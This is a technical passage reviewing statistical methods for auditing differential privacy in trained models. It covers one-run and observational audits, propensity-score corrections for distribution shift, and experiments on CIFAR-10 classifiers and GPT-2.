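Adaptivity also makes group counts easier to audit. Suppose there are 100 groups of ten and the auditor guesses only when certain. A non-adaptive auditor is certain only when a group's count is zero or ten, so it averages about 0.02 guesses per group, or two in total, which is too few to prove anything. (Keinan and colleagues give 0.002 per group, but that is the probability of making any guesses in a group.) An adaptive auditor subtracts each revealed bit from the count and becomes certain once the remaining bits must all be equal. It averages about two guesses per group, and the resulting 200 correct guesses give a lower bound on ε of about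 4.2.

Keinan and colleagues compared the two methods on a single DP-SGD training step that used every record. The ordinary bound fell once there were more than five canaries per parameter, but the adaptive bound kept rising. They have not yet tested the adaptive audit on a full training run, where the auditor would have to recalculate the privacy losses after revealing each coin.

### Coins as messages through a noisy channel

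*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* reaches a similar conclusion with information theory. It treats the private algorithm as a noisy channel, each coin as a bit sent through it, and the auditor's guess as the bit received. The mutual information between the coin and the guess measures how much one reveals about the other, from 0 bits for a useless guess to 1 bit for a perfect one.

A guarantee of f-DP puts a ceiling on this quantity, and therefore a floor under the error rate. Under 1-GDP, the ceiling is about 0.11 bits, and at least 30.9% of guesses must be wrong on average. To include interference, the analysis compares two versions of the mutual information:

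1 − h(error rate) ≤ I(coin; guess) ≤ I(coin; guess | other coins) ≤ ceiling,

where h is the binary entropy function, which rises from 0 for an error rate of zero to 1 for an error rate of one half. DP limits what the guess reveals to someone who knows the other coins. The auditor gets only the smaller amount, I(coin; guess). For XOR, with the published bit as the guess, the two amounts are 0 bits and 1 bit.

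According to the paper, a guess can reach the ceiling only if it is statistically independent of the other coins. Independence is not enough, because XOR's published bit is also independent of the other coins but is useless for guessing any single coin.

Interference also makes the result less certain. Guesses that share noise tend to be right or wrong together, so their average varies more from one audit to the next. According to the paper, a one-run audit therefore needs an algorithm with at least as many independent sources of noise as there are canaries, and enough canaries to average out chance. If Gaussian noise protects a sum with 10,000 coordinates, an auditor can give each of 10,000 canaries its own coordinate. If the sum has only a few coordinates, the auditor has to run the algorithm many times.

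This agrees with the tightness theorem of Keinan and colleagues, which also requires many records whose effects the auditor can separate. The two analyses differ on how to place canaries. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* recommends avoiding all interference, but eight canaries per parameter worked better than one in the DP-SGD test. The recommendation assumes that the auditor guesses every coin. An auditor who can abstain may gain more from having more confident guesses to choose from than they lose to interference.

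They also treat unrevealing outputs differently. In the earlier Gaussian example, the binomial bound was only 0.8 when the auditor guessed every coin. The channel analysis finds the Gaussian curve that would produce the same accuracy, which recovers almost the full ε of 4.38. Assuming a shape for the noise can therefore make up for unrevealing outputs, but not for information lost to interference.

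### How much better a one-run audit can get

The theorems of Keinan and colleagues apply to audits that count correct guesses and assume nothing about the algorithm. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) drop both restrictions. They give each canary its own parameter and add up its scores over all training steps. The sums are close to Gaussian, so they estimate the mean and variance for members and for non-members, then calculate ε from the two distributions without using guesses.

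They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 canaries and a claimed ε of 8, first correctly and then with deliberate errors in the code. They compared their results with those of the binomial theorem and of the whole-curve test by Mahloujifar and colleagues:

| Error in the code | True ε | Binomial theorem | Whole curve | Gaussian scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
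| Training steps doubled | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Sampling rate doubled | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |
| Noise set for half the clipping threshold | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |

The binomial bound stays below the claimed ε of 8 in every row, even when the true ε is 22, so an auditor who relied on it would have missed all three errors. The Gaussian method detects all three, but its 95% confidence holds only if the scores are Gaussian. They might not be if an error exposed a handful of records in an unusual way.

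Interference is harder to avoid when the auditor can insert only ordinary images and sees only the final model. Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, design sets of canaries for this case. They start from training photographs that strongly affect their own loss but have little effect on one another's. They then adjust the images to make each one easier to detect, while penalizing pairs that the model represents similarly.

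Dagréou and colleagues tested 1,000 canaries on a CIFAR-10 model trained without DP. The penalty cut interference about tenfold, and the share of members the attack found at a 5% false positive rate rose from 11% to 31%. The share was 5% for randomly chosen photographs, the same as guessing, and 22% for photographs with wrong labels. But in an audit of a model trained with DP, the new canaries did only about as well as those from an earlier, much slower method. Dagréou and colleagues acknowledge that one-run audits still find less leakage than audits with many runs.

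### What a low bound implies for the most exposed record

Suppose an auditor guesses whether each of 1,000 records was in the training data, and the model leaks nothing about 999 of them but completely exposes the other. The exposed record raises the expected number of correct guesses from 500 to 500.5, while chance typically moves the total by about 16. About 53 records would have to be completely exposed to bring the expected total near 527, the lowest score that rules out ε = 0 at 95% confidence.

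If the attack ranked those 53 records first, it could abstain on the rest, and 53 correct guesses out of 53 would give a lower bound of 2.8. With only four exposed records, even a perfect ranking would not help, because four correct guesses are too few to give a bound above zero. A bound of zero is therefore compatible with the complete exposure of several people in the audit and of any number of people outside it.

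Better statistics also cannot recover the leakage of one chosen record from a single run. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld et al., 2026) compares a one-run audit to a medical trial in which one patient's treatment can affect another's health. Each record is either in the training data or out of it, so the auditor never sees the model's behaviour on that record in both conditions. The auditor therefore cannot estimate the effect of including a particular record, but can still estimate the average effect of inclusion, provided that changing one training record has only a small effect on the model's losses.

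A low bound is more informative if the canaries are at least as exposed as any real record could be. In DP-SGD, a canary nearly meets this condition if it has its own parameter and its gradient always reaches the clipping threshold. If a method that normally recovers most of the true ε gives a low result for such canaries, the training code probably adds about as much noise as it should, and that noise protects every record. The result is still not an upper bound, and Keinan and colleagues warn that a developer could use a reassuring audit as a "fig leaf" for an algorithm with poor privacy.

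A low bound implies much less when the canaries are ordinary records. The records may leak little, they may mask one another, or too few may be exposed to affect the count. An auditor concerned about a particular person has to retrain the model with and without that person's record, or use the training process to calculate an upper bound on the record's leakage.

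## Audits of finished models with one uniform correction

One-run audits randomise the training data, so they cannot be applied to a model already in use. Training a large model again for an audit would take thousands of processor-days, and usually only the developer can change its data, so outside researchers and regulators cannot run such an audit themselves. Cebere and colleagues call this an accountability gap, because the systems that pose the greatest privacy risks are also the hardest for outsiders to check.

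An observational audit tests a finished model as it is. The auditor collects some records known to have been in the training data and some known not to have been, attacks the model to guess which are which, and counts the correct guesses. The counting works as in a one-run audit, but membership was not assigned at random, so a guess may be correct for reasons unrelated to the model.

### Where members and non-members come from

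Members of the training set are often easy to find. Wikipedia pages that predate a language model can serve as known members, and people who contributed data know their own records. Kazmi, Lautraite and colleagues (2024), in *PANORAMIA*, give the example of a hospital that trains a model jointly with others and wants to measure how much the model reveals about its patients. Canaries would not help because the hospital cares about its real records rather than a worst case.

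Non-members are harder to find. The best source is a random test set that the developer held back before training. If its records are independent draws from the same distribution as the members, the membership labels behave as if fair coins had assigned them, and the one-run test applies unchanged. Large general-purpose models often have no such set. Auditors then use text published after training ended, or synthetic records from a generative model. (Random identifiers such as cryptographic hashes are a convenient exception. An auditor can generate fresh ones with the same distribution as those in the training data, an approach that Cebere and colleagues credit to Rossi and others.)

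Newer text gives away its date, like the news articles in the earlier example, and synthetic records can carry traces of the generator.

### How a model that leaks nothing fails an audit

Cebere and colleagues illustrate the problem with an algorithm that ignores its training data and always produces the same output, so it satisfies DP with ε = 0. In their example, the known members are books published before 2020, and the known non-members are books published after 2023.

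An attacker can use vocabulary and topics to guess which books were in the training data, without consulting the model. Suppose the attacker guesses correctly for 950 out of 1,000 books. The one-run test would then give a lower bound on ε of about 2.7 at 95% confidence, even if the algorithm reveals nothing. Adding more books would increase the auditor's confidence in this false bound.

The test correctly rejects the joint hypothesis that the algorithm satisfies DP at a given ε and that fair coins decided membership. Here only the second part is false. This is confounding, as when medical researchers give a drug to younger patients, compare them with older ones, and attribute the difference in health to the drug.

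### Measuring what the features reveal

The propensity score π(x), the probability that a record is a member given only its features, depends on how the auditor assembled the audit set. If the set had nine members for every non-member and the features were unrelated to membership, π(x) would be 0.9 for every record.

A balanced design, with as many members as non-members, removes this effect. Bayes' rule then gives

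π(x) / (1 − π(x)) = p₁(x) / p₀(x),

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of the features x among members and among non-members. The logarithm of this ratio is zero if such records are equally common in both groups. Its absolute value is the feature leakage ε_DS(x), which is now on the same scale as a privacy loss. A record with π(x) = 0.8 is of a kind four times as common among members, so its feature leakage is log 4, or 1.39.

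The attacker also sees the trained model θ. Applying Bayes' rule again, for a member and for a non-member, gives

Pr[member | x, θ] = π(x) · p(θ | x, member) / p(θ | x),

Pr[non-member | x, θ] = (1 − π(x)) · p(θ | x, non-member) / p(θ | x).

Dividing the first line by the second cancels p(θ | x), and taking logarithms gives the sum introduced at the start. The model term compares training with x to training without it, and the rest of the data has the same distribution in both cases. ε-DP therefore bounds this term between −ε and ε.

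The two terms can point in opposite directions, for instance when the model remembers an old book that reads like a new one. In the worst case they point the same way, and the probability of a correct guess is at most

e^(ε + ε_DS(x)) / (1 + e^(ε + ε_DS(x))).

For the constant algorithm, the model term is zero for every book, and the feature term accounts for all the attacker's success.

### Treating the shift as a first mechanism

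Cebere and colleagues call their method Zero-Run, because it needs no training run at all. Its uniform correction treats the difference between the two groups as if it were a privacy leak from a separate algorithm. The secret data are now the membership bits, and two mechanisms use them in turn:

1. The shift mechanism reads the bits and draws one record for each, from the members' distribution or the non-members' distribution as the bit directs.
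2. The training algorithm runs on the records whose bits say "member", together with the rest of the training data.

The auditor sees the outputs of both mechanisms, which are the audit records and the model. The first mechanism, which nobody actually runs, describes how the audit set could have arisen, assuming the records are independent draws from the two distributions.

Changing one bit changes the distribution of only one record, from p₁ to p₀ or back. The privacy loss for that bit is log(p₁(x)/p₀(x)), whose absolute value is the feature leakage. The shift mechanism therefore satisfies DP with

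ε̄_DS = sup over x of ε_DS(x).

Privacy losses add up when one mechanism follows another, even if the second uses the output of the first. If the training algorithm satisfies ε-DP, the two mechanisms together therefore satisfy (ε + ε̄_DS)-DP. The auditor can run an ordinary one-run test on the combination, and if the test rejects ε + ε̄_DS, the training algorithm does not satisfy ε-DP. In practice, the auditor subtracts ε̄_DS from the uncorrected lower bound. In the example with the books, if π(x) ranges from 0.05 to 0.95, ε̄_DS is 2.94. This is larger than the uncorrected bound of 2.7, so the corrected bound is zero, which is correct for an algorithm that leaks nothing.

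The theorem also covers whole trade-off curves, which gives a version for μ-GDP. The auditor first replaces the shift with a pair of Gaussians that is at least as easy to tell apart. The distance between their means is

μ̄_DS = 2Φ⁻¹( e^(ε̄_DS) / (1 + e^(ε̄_DS)) ).

Two independent Gaussian signals combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, so the combined mechanism satisfies GDP with √(μ² + μ̄_DS²). An auditor who measures μ_total for the combination can attribute √(μ_total² − μ̄_DS²) to the training algorithm. With π(x) between 0.2 and 0.8, μ̄_DS is 1.68, and a measured value of 2 leaves about 1.08. (One passage in the paper adds the two values of μ directly. That is also valid, but it would leave only 0.32.)

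### The price of a supremum

The uniform correction adjusts every guess by the amount needed for the most revealing features any record could have. The table lists this amount for several ranges of π(x), along with the accuracy an auditor must exceed to certify ε = 1.

| Range of π(x) | ε̄_DS | μ̄_DS | Accuracy needed to certify ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 0 | 0 | 73.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 80.3% |
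| 0.2 to 0.8 | 1.39 | 1.68 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 2.20 | 2.56 | 96.1% |
| 0.01 to 0.99 | 4.60 | 4.65 | 99.6% |

These figures do not account for chance. With 1,000 guesses and 95% confidence, the auditor would need about 755 correct guesses in the first row and about 930 in the third. In the last row, even 1,000 correct guesses would give a bound of 5.81 before correction and only about 1.2 after it.

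The correction is just as large when nearly all records have uninformative features. Suppose π(x) is 0.5 for 990 of 1,000 records and 0.8 for the other ten. Someone who saw only the features would guess right about 50.3% of the time, but the correction treats every guess as if the features alone could make it 80% reliable. On the 990 ordinary records, an attacker can exceed 80% accuracy only if ε is above 1.39. If the true ε is 1, the audit will almost certainly report zero, and adding ordinary records will not help.

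The correction is exact only when the guesses fall on records whose features are as revealing as the supremum, and when the model and the features point to the same answer about membership. Auditors would least like to rely on these records. Yang, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) found in *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* that the correction often gave loose or near-zero bounds as the shift grew.

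### Setting aside the most extreme records

A few unusual records can make the supremum enormous. A book that mentions the date of its own printing might have a propensity score of 0.999, which would raise the charge to 6.9. Cebere and colleagues therefore require only approximate overlap. The propensity score must lie between η and 1 − η with probability at least 1 − δ_DS, both for members and for non-members. The charge is then log((1 − η)/η), and the rare records outside the range count towards δ instead. If the combined mechanism violates DP at ε + ε̄_DS and

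1 − (1 − δ)(1 − δ_DS),

the training algorithm is not (ε, δ)-DP. For small values, this expression is roughly δ + δ_DS.

The exempt share has to be very small, because the binomial theorem multiplies δ by twice the number of audit records. Suppose an auditor guesses on all 1,000 records, π(x) is between 0.2 and 0.8 for every non-exempt record, and the auditor wants only to rule out ε = 0. With no exempt records, this takes about 820 correct guesses. With δ_DS = 0.1%, it takes about 830, which is acceptable if the exemption greatly reduces ε̄_DS. With δ_DS = 1%, even 1,000 correct guesses would not be enough. The limit is this strict because the theorem also covers cases where the revealing records are concentrated in a few audits, although independent sampling makes such cases very unlikely.

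For μ-GDP, the auditor can build δ_DS into the trade-off curve under test. Cebere and colleagues also describe a shortcut that keeps the curve unchanged and adds δ_DS to the audit's error probability. This shortcut seems unsafe when there are many records. Suppose the features reveal membership for 5% of 1,000 records and almost nothing about the membership of the rest. An attacker who guesses only on those 50 or so records will always be right, even if the model is constant. The shortcut would then reject a perfectly private algorithm almost every time, though it allows for only an extra 5% of audits to be wrong.

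### Why no audit works without overlap

If every record's features determine its membership, the supremum is infinite and the uniform correction leaves no usable bound. Cebere and colleagues prove that no other method can avoid this. Their proof compares two algorithms, which the books example can illustrate.

- Algorithm A ignores its data and publishes a rule that marks every book from before 2020 as a member.
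- Algorithm A′ publishes a rule that marks the same books, plus any newer book in its training data.

A satisfies DP with ε = 0. A′ does not satisfy ε-DP for any ε, because adding one newer book to the training data is certain to change the published rule. But if the training data contain only old books, A and A′ publish the same rule. A valid audit at 95% confidence may reject A in at most 5% of cases. The evidence about A′ is the same, so the audit can reject A′ in at most 5% of cases too.

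The undetected violation affects only newer books, and this training set has none. Removing any of the old books would not change the output of A′, so the actual members are as safe as under A. The proof shows that, without overlap, no audit can reliably detect violations of a worst-case guarantee, but it does not give an example of a model that exposes its real members and escapes detection.

If a real member's features already make its membership certain, the feature term in the log-odds formula is infinite. The attacker then guesses correctly whatever the model adds, so the attacker's success is no evidence about the model.

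### PANORAMIA and the closeness constant

Kazmi and colleagues had used a uniform correction two years earlier, in an audit where the auditor generates the non-members. Their auditor knows some of the training data and uses part of it to train a generative model. The auditor then pairs each remaining known member with a synthetic record and tosses a fair coin to decide which of the two to present. The coin toss balances the design, but it happens after training and does not change the model.

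The correction depends on how closely the generator G matches the distribution of real records, D. Kazmi and colleagues call G c-close if, for every record x,

Pr_G[x] ≥ e^(−c) · Pr_D[x].

A real record can therefore be at most e^c times as likely under D as under G. The condition is one-sided and allows the generator to produce some obvious fakes, because PANORAMIA counts only guesses of "member" and an obvious fake doesn't help anyone identify a real record. A guess of "member" based on the features alone is right with probability at most e^c/(1 + e^c), and a guess that also uses the model is right with probability at most e^(c+ε)/(1 + e^(c+ε)).

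Nobody knows c in advance, so the auditor trains two classifiers. The baseline classifier takes only the record as input, and its accuracy gives a lower bound on c. The attack classifier also takes the audited model's loss on the record, and its accuracy gives a lower bound on c + ε. PANORAMIA reports the second bound minus the first. Each test uses half of the allowed error probability, with a further correction for trying many thresholds.

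The comparison is fair only if the baseline is as good as possible. An attack might beat the baseline because the audited model's loss is a useful summary of an image, whether or not the image was a member. Kazmi and colleagues therefore give the baseline the loss of a helper model with the same task and architecture but trained on synthetic data. On CIFAR-10, this raised the estimate of c by up to 1.19, which an auditor could otherwise have mistaken for leakage from the audited model.

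PANORAMIA's result is still not a lower bound on ε, as Kazmi and colleagues acknowledge. If the value subtracted for c is too small, the remainder is too large. For one image classifier, the two bounds were 2.44 and 2.76, a difference of about 0.3. If a stronger baseline had shown that c was at least 2.8, there would have been no evidence of leakage. A lower bound on ε would require an upper bound on c, which no classifier can provide because a better one may always exist.

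The uniform Zero-Run correction has the same structure, with log((1 − η)/η) in place of c, and Cebere and colleagues describe PANORAMIA as a special case. Their version works with non-members from any source, needs only a classifier that estimates π(x), and covers μ-GDP. It gives a valid lower bound if the assumed range of π(x) is at least as wide as the true range. An unsure auditor should therefore assume a wider range, but cannot confirm from data alone that it is wide enough.

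### Auditing only the label

In *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy*, Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues (2026) avoid much of the problem by treating a record's features as public and protecting only its label. In a log of online advertisements, for example, the features describe the user and the advertisement, and the label shows whether the user clicked.

After training, the auditor draws a substitute label for each record from the predictions of a second model, the proxy. A coin toss, also made after training as in PANORAMIA, decides whether the attacker sees the true label or the substitute, and the attacker guesses which it is. Both versions of a record have the same features, so the attacker cannot tell them apart from the features alone. The auditor can use every training record. An earlier checkpoint of the audited model can serve as the proxy if the audit uses only data added after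 that checkpoint.

The remaining shift is the difference between the true labels and the proxy's labels for records with the same features. Kalemaj and colleagues bound it by τ, the largest total variation distance between the two label distributions for any x. They then add τ to the recursion that Mahloujifar and colleagues use to test a whole trade-off curve f. With m records, r guesses, and probability p_i of exactly i correct guesses, the condition becomes

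Σ (i/m) · p_i ≤ 1 − f( τ + Σ ((r − i + 1)/m) · p_{i−1} ),

where both sums run over the same set of counts i.

This uniform correction can also greatly weaken an audit. The left side is never more than r/m, and the right side is never less than τ. If τ is at least r/m, the condition holds for every curve and the audit cannot reject anything. An auditor who guesses on only the most revealing 1% of records therefore learns nothing once τ reaches 0.01. In simulations with randomised response, Kalemaj and colleagues found that the measured ε was near zero from that point on. Guessing on more records can help, but the added records are less revealing.

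They advise setting τ = 0 if the proxy is the best available predictor, arguing that an attacker with similar resources could not tell its labels from real ones. This is a strong assumption for photographs, because a proxy will sometimes label an aeroplane as a cat, and a person would recognise the substituted label at once. If the audited model generalises better than the proxy, its predictions will also favour the true label for records it has not memorised, and the audit would count that advantage as leakage.

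With τ = 0, Kalemaj and colleagues audited several training methods that protect labels, using 10,000 records from CIFAR-10 and 200,000 from Criteo, an advertising dataset. The ranges below cover the average results for the different methods:

| Proved ε for labels | Measured on CIFAR-10 | Measured on Criteo |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | not tested | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.43 to 0.90 | 0.34 to 0.61 |
| 2 | not tested | 0.52 to 0.75 |
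| 4 | not tested | 1.04 to 1.28 |
| 8 | not tested | 1.26 to 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.86 to 2.22 | not tested |
| No guarantee | 2.13 to 2.53 | 1.31 to 1.60 |

The results were similar to those of a membership inference attack that used held-out records, but slightly too high, because Kalemaj and colleagues tried 100 numbers of guesses and reported the best. When they fixed the share of guesses at 1%, the CIFAR-10 range for ε = 1 fell to between 0.41 and 0.81.

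No average exceeds its proved bound, but this is weak support for setting τ to zero. At the larger values of ε, the attacks recover so little of the permitted leakage that the audit could overstate the leakage considerably without exceeding the bound. The simulations with randomised response are a better check because the audit can come close to the true ε. Substitute labels from a simple proxy gave nearly the same results as labels from the true distribution, but the proxy's task was easy because the simulated data came from a few overlapping Gaussian clusters.

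## What observational audits found and where they failed

The uniform correction charges every guess for the most revealing features any record could have. Zero-Run also has a pointwise correction, which adjusts each guess only for its own record's feature leakage. It discards some guesses at random and keeps each one with a probability that falls as that leakage rises. For μ-GDP, this probability is e^(−ε_DS(x)). Both corrections depend on the propensity score π(x). The true scores for real text or photographs are unknown, so the auditor must estimate them, and errors in the estimates affect the privacy bound.

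### What a classifier can tell without the model

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, examined six datasets that researchers had assembled after a language model's release to test membership inference attacks. More than ten papers had used them. Such datasets typically take members from before the model's training cutoff and non-members from the same sources after it. Meeus and colleagues trained a classifier on the words in each text, ignoring their order and without access to the model. It often separated the two groups better than the published attacks did. The attacks may still have detected some memorisation, but we cannot tell how much from their scores.

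Meeus and colleagues recommend bringing back randomisation where possible. Some developers of open models release a random test split, and others could insert random sequences before training or fine-tune a model on a random half of a small dataset. For data that already exist, they suggest, among other options, adapting regression discontinuity to compare texts from just before and just after the cutoff, since the language would hardly have changed between them.

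### Estimating the propensity score

Cebere and colleagues keep the unrandomised data and estimate how much the data alone reveal about membership. They first convert each record into a list of numbers, 1,024 for a text and 768 for an image, using a public encoder, a neural network that other researchers trained for general use. They then train a classifier on equal numbers of members and non-members to tell the two apart. The encoder has to be independent of the audited model. If the classifier had access to the model's loss on a record, it would pick up the leakage that the audit should measure, and the correction would remove it.

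The rest of the procedure has three parts.

1. The auditor splits the records into five groups and scores each group with a classifier trained on the other four. This is called cross-fitting. A classifier that had already seen a record's label could simply remember it and give a score too close to 0 or 1.
2. The auditor calibrates the scores, so that about 80% of the records with a score of 0.8 really are members. A classifier can rank records well and still give badly scaled probabilities, and the correction uses the probabilities themselves. On CIFAR-10, calibration cut the average error of one classifier, a random forest, from about 5% to about 1%.
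3. The auditor draws new samples from the members and the non-members, with replacement, refits everything and recomputes the lower bound on μ. After 600 such bootstrap refits, the auditor reports the value that only 2.5% of the results fall below. The audit's own test uses the other 2.5% of the allowed error, for 95% confidence overall.

Cebere and colleagues leave extreme scores as they are, because a score near 0 or 1 is evidence that the record has no counterpart in the other group. They also repeat the procedure with several kinds of classifier and report the whole range of bounds.

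### Errors that matter and errors that do not

Overestimating the overlap between members and non-members can make an audit invalid, while underestimating it only wastes evidence. Suppose the true score is 0.8 for some group of records. With the exact score, the μ-GDP audit keeps 25% of the guesses about them. An estimate of 0.9 understates the overlap, and the audit keeps only 11%. An estimate of 0.7 overstates it, so the audit keeps 43% and may count information that came from the features as leakage from the model. The audit stays valid, whatever the number of records, if every estimated score is at least as far from one half as the true one.

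Nobody can check this condition on real data, and the bootstrap gives a weaker guarantee. Resampling approximates how results would vary from one sample of records to another, but the approximation becomes accurate only as the sample grows. The bootstrap also requires the privacy bound to change smoothly with the propensity scores, a condition that Cebere and colleagues describe as unverifiable in practice.

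The bootstrap also misses any error that all 600 refits share. If the encoder discards a revealing detail, such as the format of a date, every refit will overestimate the overlap in the same way. Switching to another classifier doesn't help if it uses the same encoder, so Cebere and colleagues advise auditors to vary both.

A sceptic can refute a published propensity model by building a better one. Suppose the published scores imply that features alone identify membership with at most 70% accuracy. If the sceptic's classifier gets 800 of 1,000 new records right without using the audited model, the published scores must be wrong. To audit the propensity model formally, the sceptic makes guesses based only on features, applies the pointwise correction with the published scores, and tests whether ε = 0. Because the guesses don't use the audited model, a rejection is evidence against the scores.

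A sceptic can never certify the propensity scores, just as no one could use a classifier to certify PANORAMIA's closeness constant. Cebere and colleagues therefore want auditors to release the propensity model and the audit records with the result, so that others can try to refute it.

### A test with a known answer

To check the corrections against a known μ, Cebere and colleagues tossed a coin to decide whether each of 20,000 artificial records was a member. For each record, the algorithm takes 1 for a member or 0 for a non-member, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.5, and publishes the result. The true μ is therefore 1/1.5, or 2/3.

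The researchers then added hints about membership that had nothing to do with the algorithm. At shift level λ, a share λ/4 of the records get a hint, and each hint is correct with probability e^λ/(1 + e^λ). At λ = 1, a quarter of the records have hints, which are right 73% of the time. At λ = 4, every record has a hint, and the hints are right 98% of the time. The published numbers are the same at every shift level, so any rise in the measured leakage comes from the hints and not the algorithm.

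Without hints, the corrected and uncorrected audits give similar bounds, somewhat below the true μ of 2/3, which is typical of one-run methods. As the hints get stronger, the uncorrected bound rises above 2/3 and becomes invalid. Both corrected bounds stay valid, but the uniform correction soon loses power. At λ = 1 it already assumes a shift of μ̄_DS = 1.23 for every record, almost twice the true μ, although three quarters of the records have no hint.

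The pointwise correction still gives informative bounds at moderate shifts because, with exact scores, it keeps every guess about a record without a hint and 37% of the guesses about the others. At λ = 4 it would keep fewer than 2% of all guesses, so it too eventually loses power.

### Four ways to train an image classifier

For an audit on CIFAR-10, Cebere and colleagues first tried to reuse PANORAMIA's generated images as non-members. The images look realistic, but every propensity classifier they tested could distinguish them from real photographs, with an AUC of about 0.915 to 0.975 (guessing gives 0.5). The distributions of generated and real images therefore overlapped too little for a useful bound.

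They replaced these images with output from a diffusion model, a newer kind of image generator. From 104,000 candidates they chose 50,000 that together matched the variety and difficulty of the real photographs. They kept ambiguous images because a set of only easy ones would have been simple to recognise. The AUC fell to between 0.64 and 0.68, and the pointwise correction could keep 55% to 70% of the guesses.

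The audited models were versions of one large network, trained without DP for 100 passes over the 50,000 real training photographs. In two versions, most of the network came from earlier training on ImageNet and stayed frozen, so that only a new final part, the head, could learn. The ranges cover four kinds of propensity classifier:

| Training method | Trainable parameters | Corrected lower bound on μ |
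|---|---|---|
| Frozen network, linear head | 20,490 | 0.029 to 0.083 |
| Frozen network, multilayer (MLP) head | 16.8 million | 0.587 to 0.652 |
| Pretrained network, all parameters trained | 66.9 million | 0.434 to 0.507 |
| All parameters trained from scratch | 66.9 million | 0.576 to 0.622 |

If a fair coin toss decides whether a record is in the training set, an attacker can guess the outcome with at most 62% accuracy under μ-GDP with μ = 0.6. At the linear head's highest bound, the maximum is below 52%. This low result is unsurprising because a linear head has few parameters with which to memorise individual photographs. The number of parameters doesn't fully explain the results, though, because the MLP head has a higher bound than the fully fine-tuned network despite having fewer parameters. These results do not settle which of the two leaks more, because each method had only one training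 run and a weaker attack can also produce a lower bound.

Two checks support the correction. The corrected bounds start near zero and rise during training, even though real and generated images differ from the start. Cebere and colleagues also ran the audit with real test photographs as non-members, which needs no correction. After the first few passes, this gave higher bounds than the corrected audit, so the correction appears to understate leakage somewhat rather than overstate it. The uncorrected audit with generated images gave much higher bounds than the corrected one.

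### A language model at three stages of training

The text experiment used GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Cebere and colleagues fine-tuned it for 200 passes over 95,085 passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, each 64 tokens long. For non-members, a separately trained copy of GPT-2-small wrote continuations of other WikiText passages. The propensity classifiers again had an AUC of 0.64 to 0.68, and the correction could keep about 60% to 70% of the guesses. The audit covered three checkpoints from the same training run:

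| Passes over the data | Corrected lower bound on μ | Uncorrected value |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.172 to 0.211 | 0.725 |
| 75 | 0.498 to 0.577 | 1.399 |
| 150 | 0.670 to 0.758 | 1.856 |

The uncorrected values are not valid bounds. The last one would imply that an attacker could guess a coin toss with 82% accuracy, while the corrected range implies 63% to 65%. Switching among six propensity classifiers changes the corrected bound by at most 0.088, which is less than it rises from one checkpoint to the next.

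Cebere and colleagues argue that the rise must come from the model, because the audit records were the same at every checkpoint. That is right, but the model could have become better at recognising natural Wikipedia prose in general, which would separate real passages from generated ones without revealing membership. They point out that the model's loss on unseen passages got worse, which suggests memorisation instead. The 10,565 real passages held out from training could test this more directly, as the test photographs did for CIFAR-10.

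### When the two groups barely overlap

Two collections of emails show what the impossibility proof means in practice. Earlier researchers measured how readily Pythia, a family of open language models, reproduces the Enron emails in its training data, using emails from the TREC spam collection as non-members for comparison. Cebere and colleagues tested whether these two collections could support a privacy audit. Five kinds of classifier separated them with an AUC near 0.98.

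The 15,223 Enron emails provided only as much usable evidence as 297 equally weighted emails, even with the classifier that found the most overlap. More than a third of all scores were below 0.01 or above 0.99. The scores were well calibrated, so better estimation would not have helped. The corrected lower bound was 0, whereas an uncorrected audit would have reported strong leakage.

A test set from the same source can also fail to match the training set. One test split of iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, is nominally matched because it uses the same camera locations as the training set. Some classifiers could still tell the two apart, with an AUC of up to 0.847, and the effective sample fell to as little as 14% of the records. The two sets differed in their mix of species and in the animals' distance from the camera. An auditor should therefore measure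 the overlap between the two distributions even when the developer describes a test set as matched.

### Near-duplicates and other dependent records

Even when the two groups match perfectly, near-duplicate records can make an audit underestimate leakage. iWildCam contains bursts of nearly identical frames of the same animal. If a random split puts one frame in the training set and the next in the test set, the model will respond to both in much the same way. The attacker cannot tell the member from the non-member, so the audit finds little leakage even if the model has memorised the animal. The lower bound is still valid, but it may falsely reassure people.

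A developer who knows the audit records in advance could manipulate the audit by training on close copies of the non-members. Using non-members created after training prevents this, but newer records are also the most likely to differ from the members. Removing near-duplicates can also make the two groups differ. A widely used benchmark for attacks on language models began as a random split of the Pile, and Meeus and colleagues warn that later deduplication may have made its members and non-members differ.

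Generated data rarely reproduce the links between records. Real emails in a thread quote one another and share names and headers, but a generator that writes each email separately loses these links. The Zero-Run theorems also assume that the audit records are independent draws, which the experiments only approximate. Cebere and colleagues chose the CIFAR-10 images jointly to cover the real ones, and their text generator wrote eight continuations of each prompt.

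### Reweighting the attack's average success

Even and colleagues use propensity scores for a different purpose. They estimate how well an attack would separate members from non-members if the two groups had the same features. If Y is the attack's score for a record, n₁ is the number of members, and each sum runs over one group, the corrected difference between the groups is

(1/n₁) · Σ_members Y − (1/n₁) · Σ_non-members [π(x) / (1 − π(x))] · Y.

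A non-member with propensity score π(x) = 0.8 gets a weight of 4, and one with π(x) = 0.2 gets a weight of 0.25, so the weighted non-members resemble the members. The estimate becomes unstable when some propensity scores are close to 1, because a few non-members then carry most of the weight. A second version also predicts the attack's score from a record's features, using a model fitted only to non-members. With enough data, this version approaches the right answer if either the propensity scores or the predictions are correct.

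They tested the method where a matched comparison was available. In a test on CIFAR-10, 90% of the members were clean images and 10% were noisy, with the proportions reversed for non-members. The raw AUC was 0.72 and the corrected AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.65 on a matched test set. In a second test, they fine-tuned a small Pythia model on titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration and used titles from Trump's second term as non-members. Correction lowered the AUC from above 0.95 to about 0.6, close to the result with Biden titles left out of fine-tuning. Because the two groups are so easy to separate, the corrected figure probably depends on a small number of similar titles.

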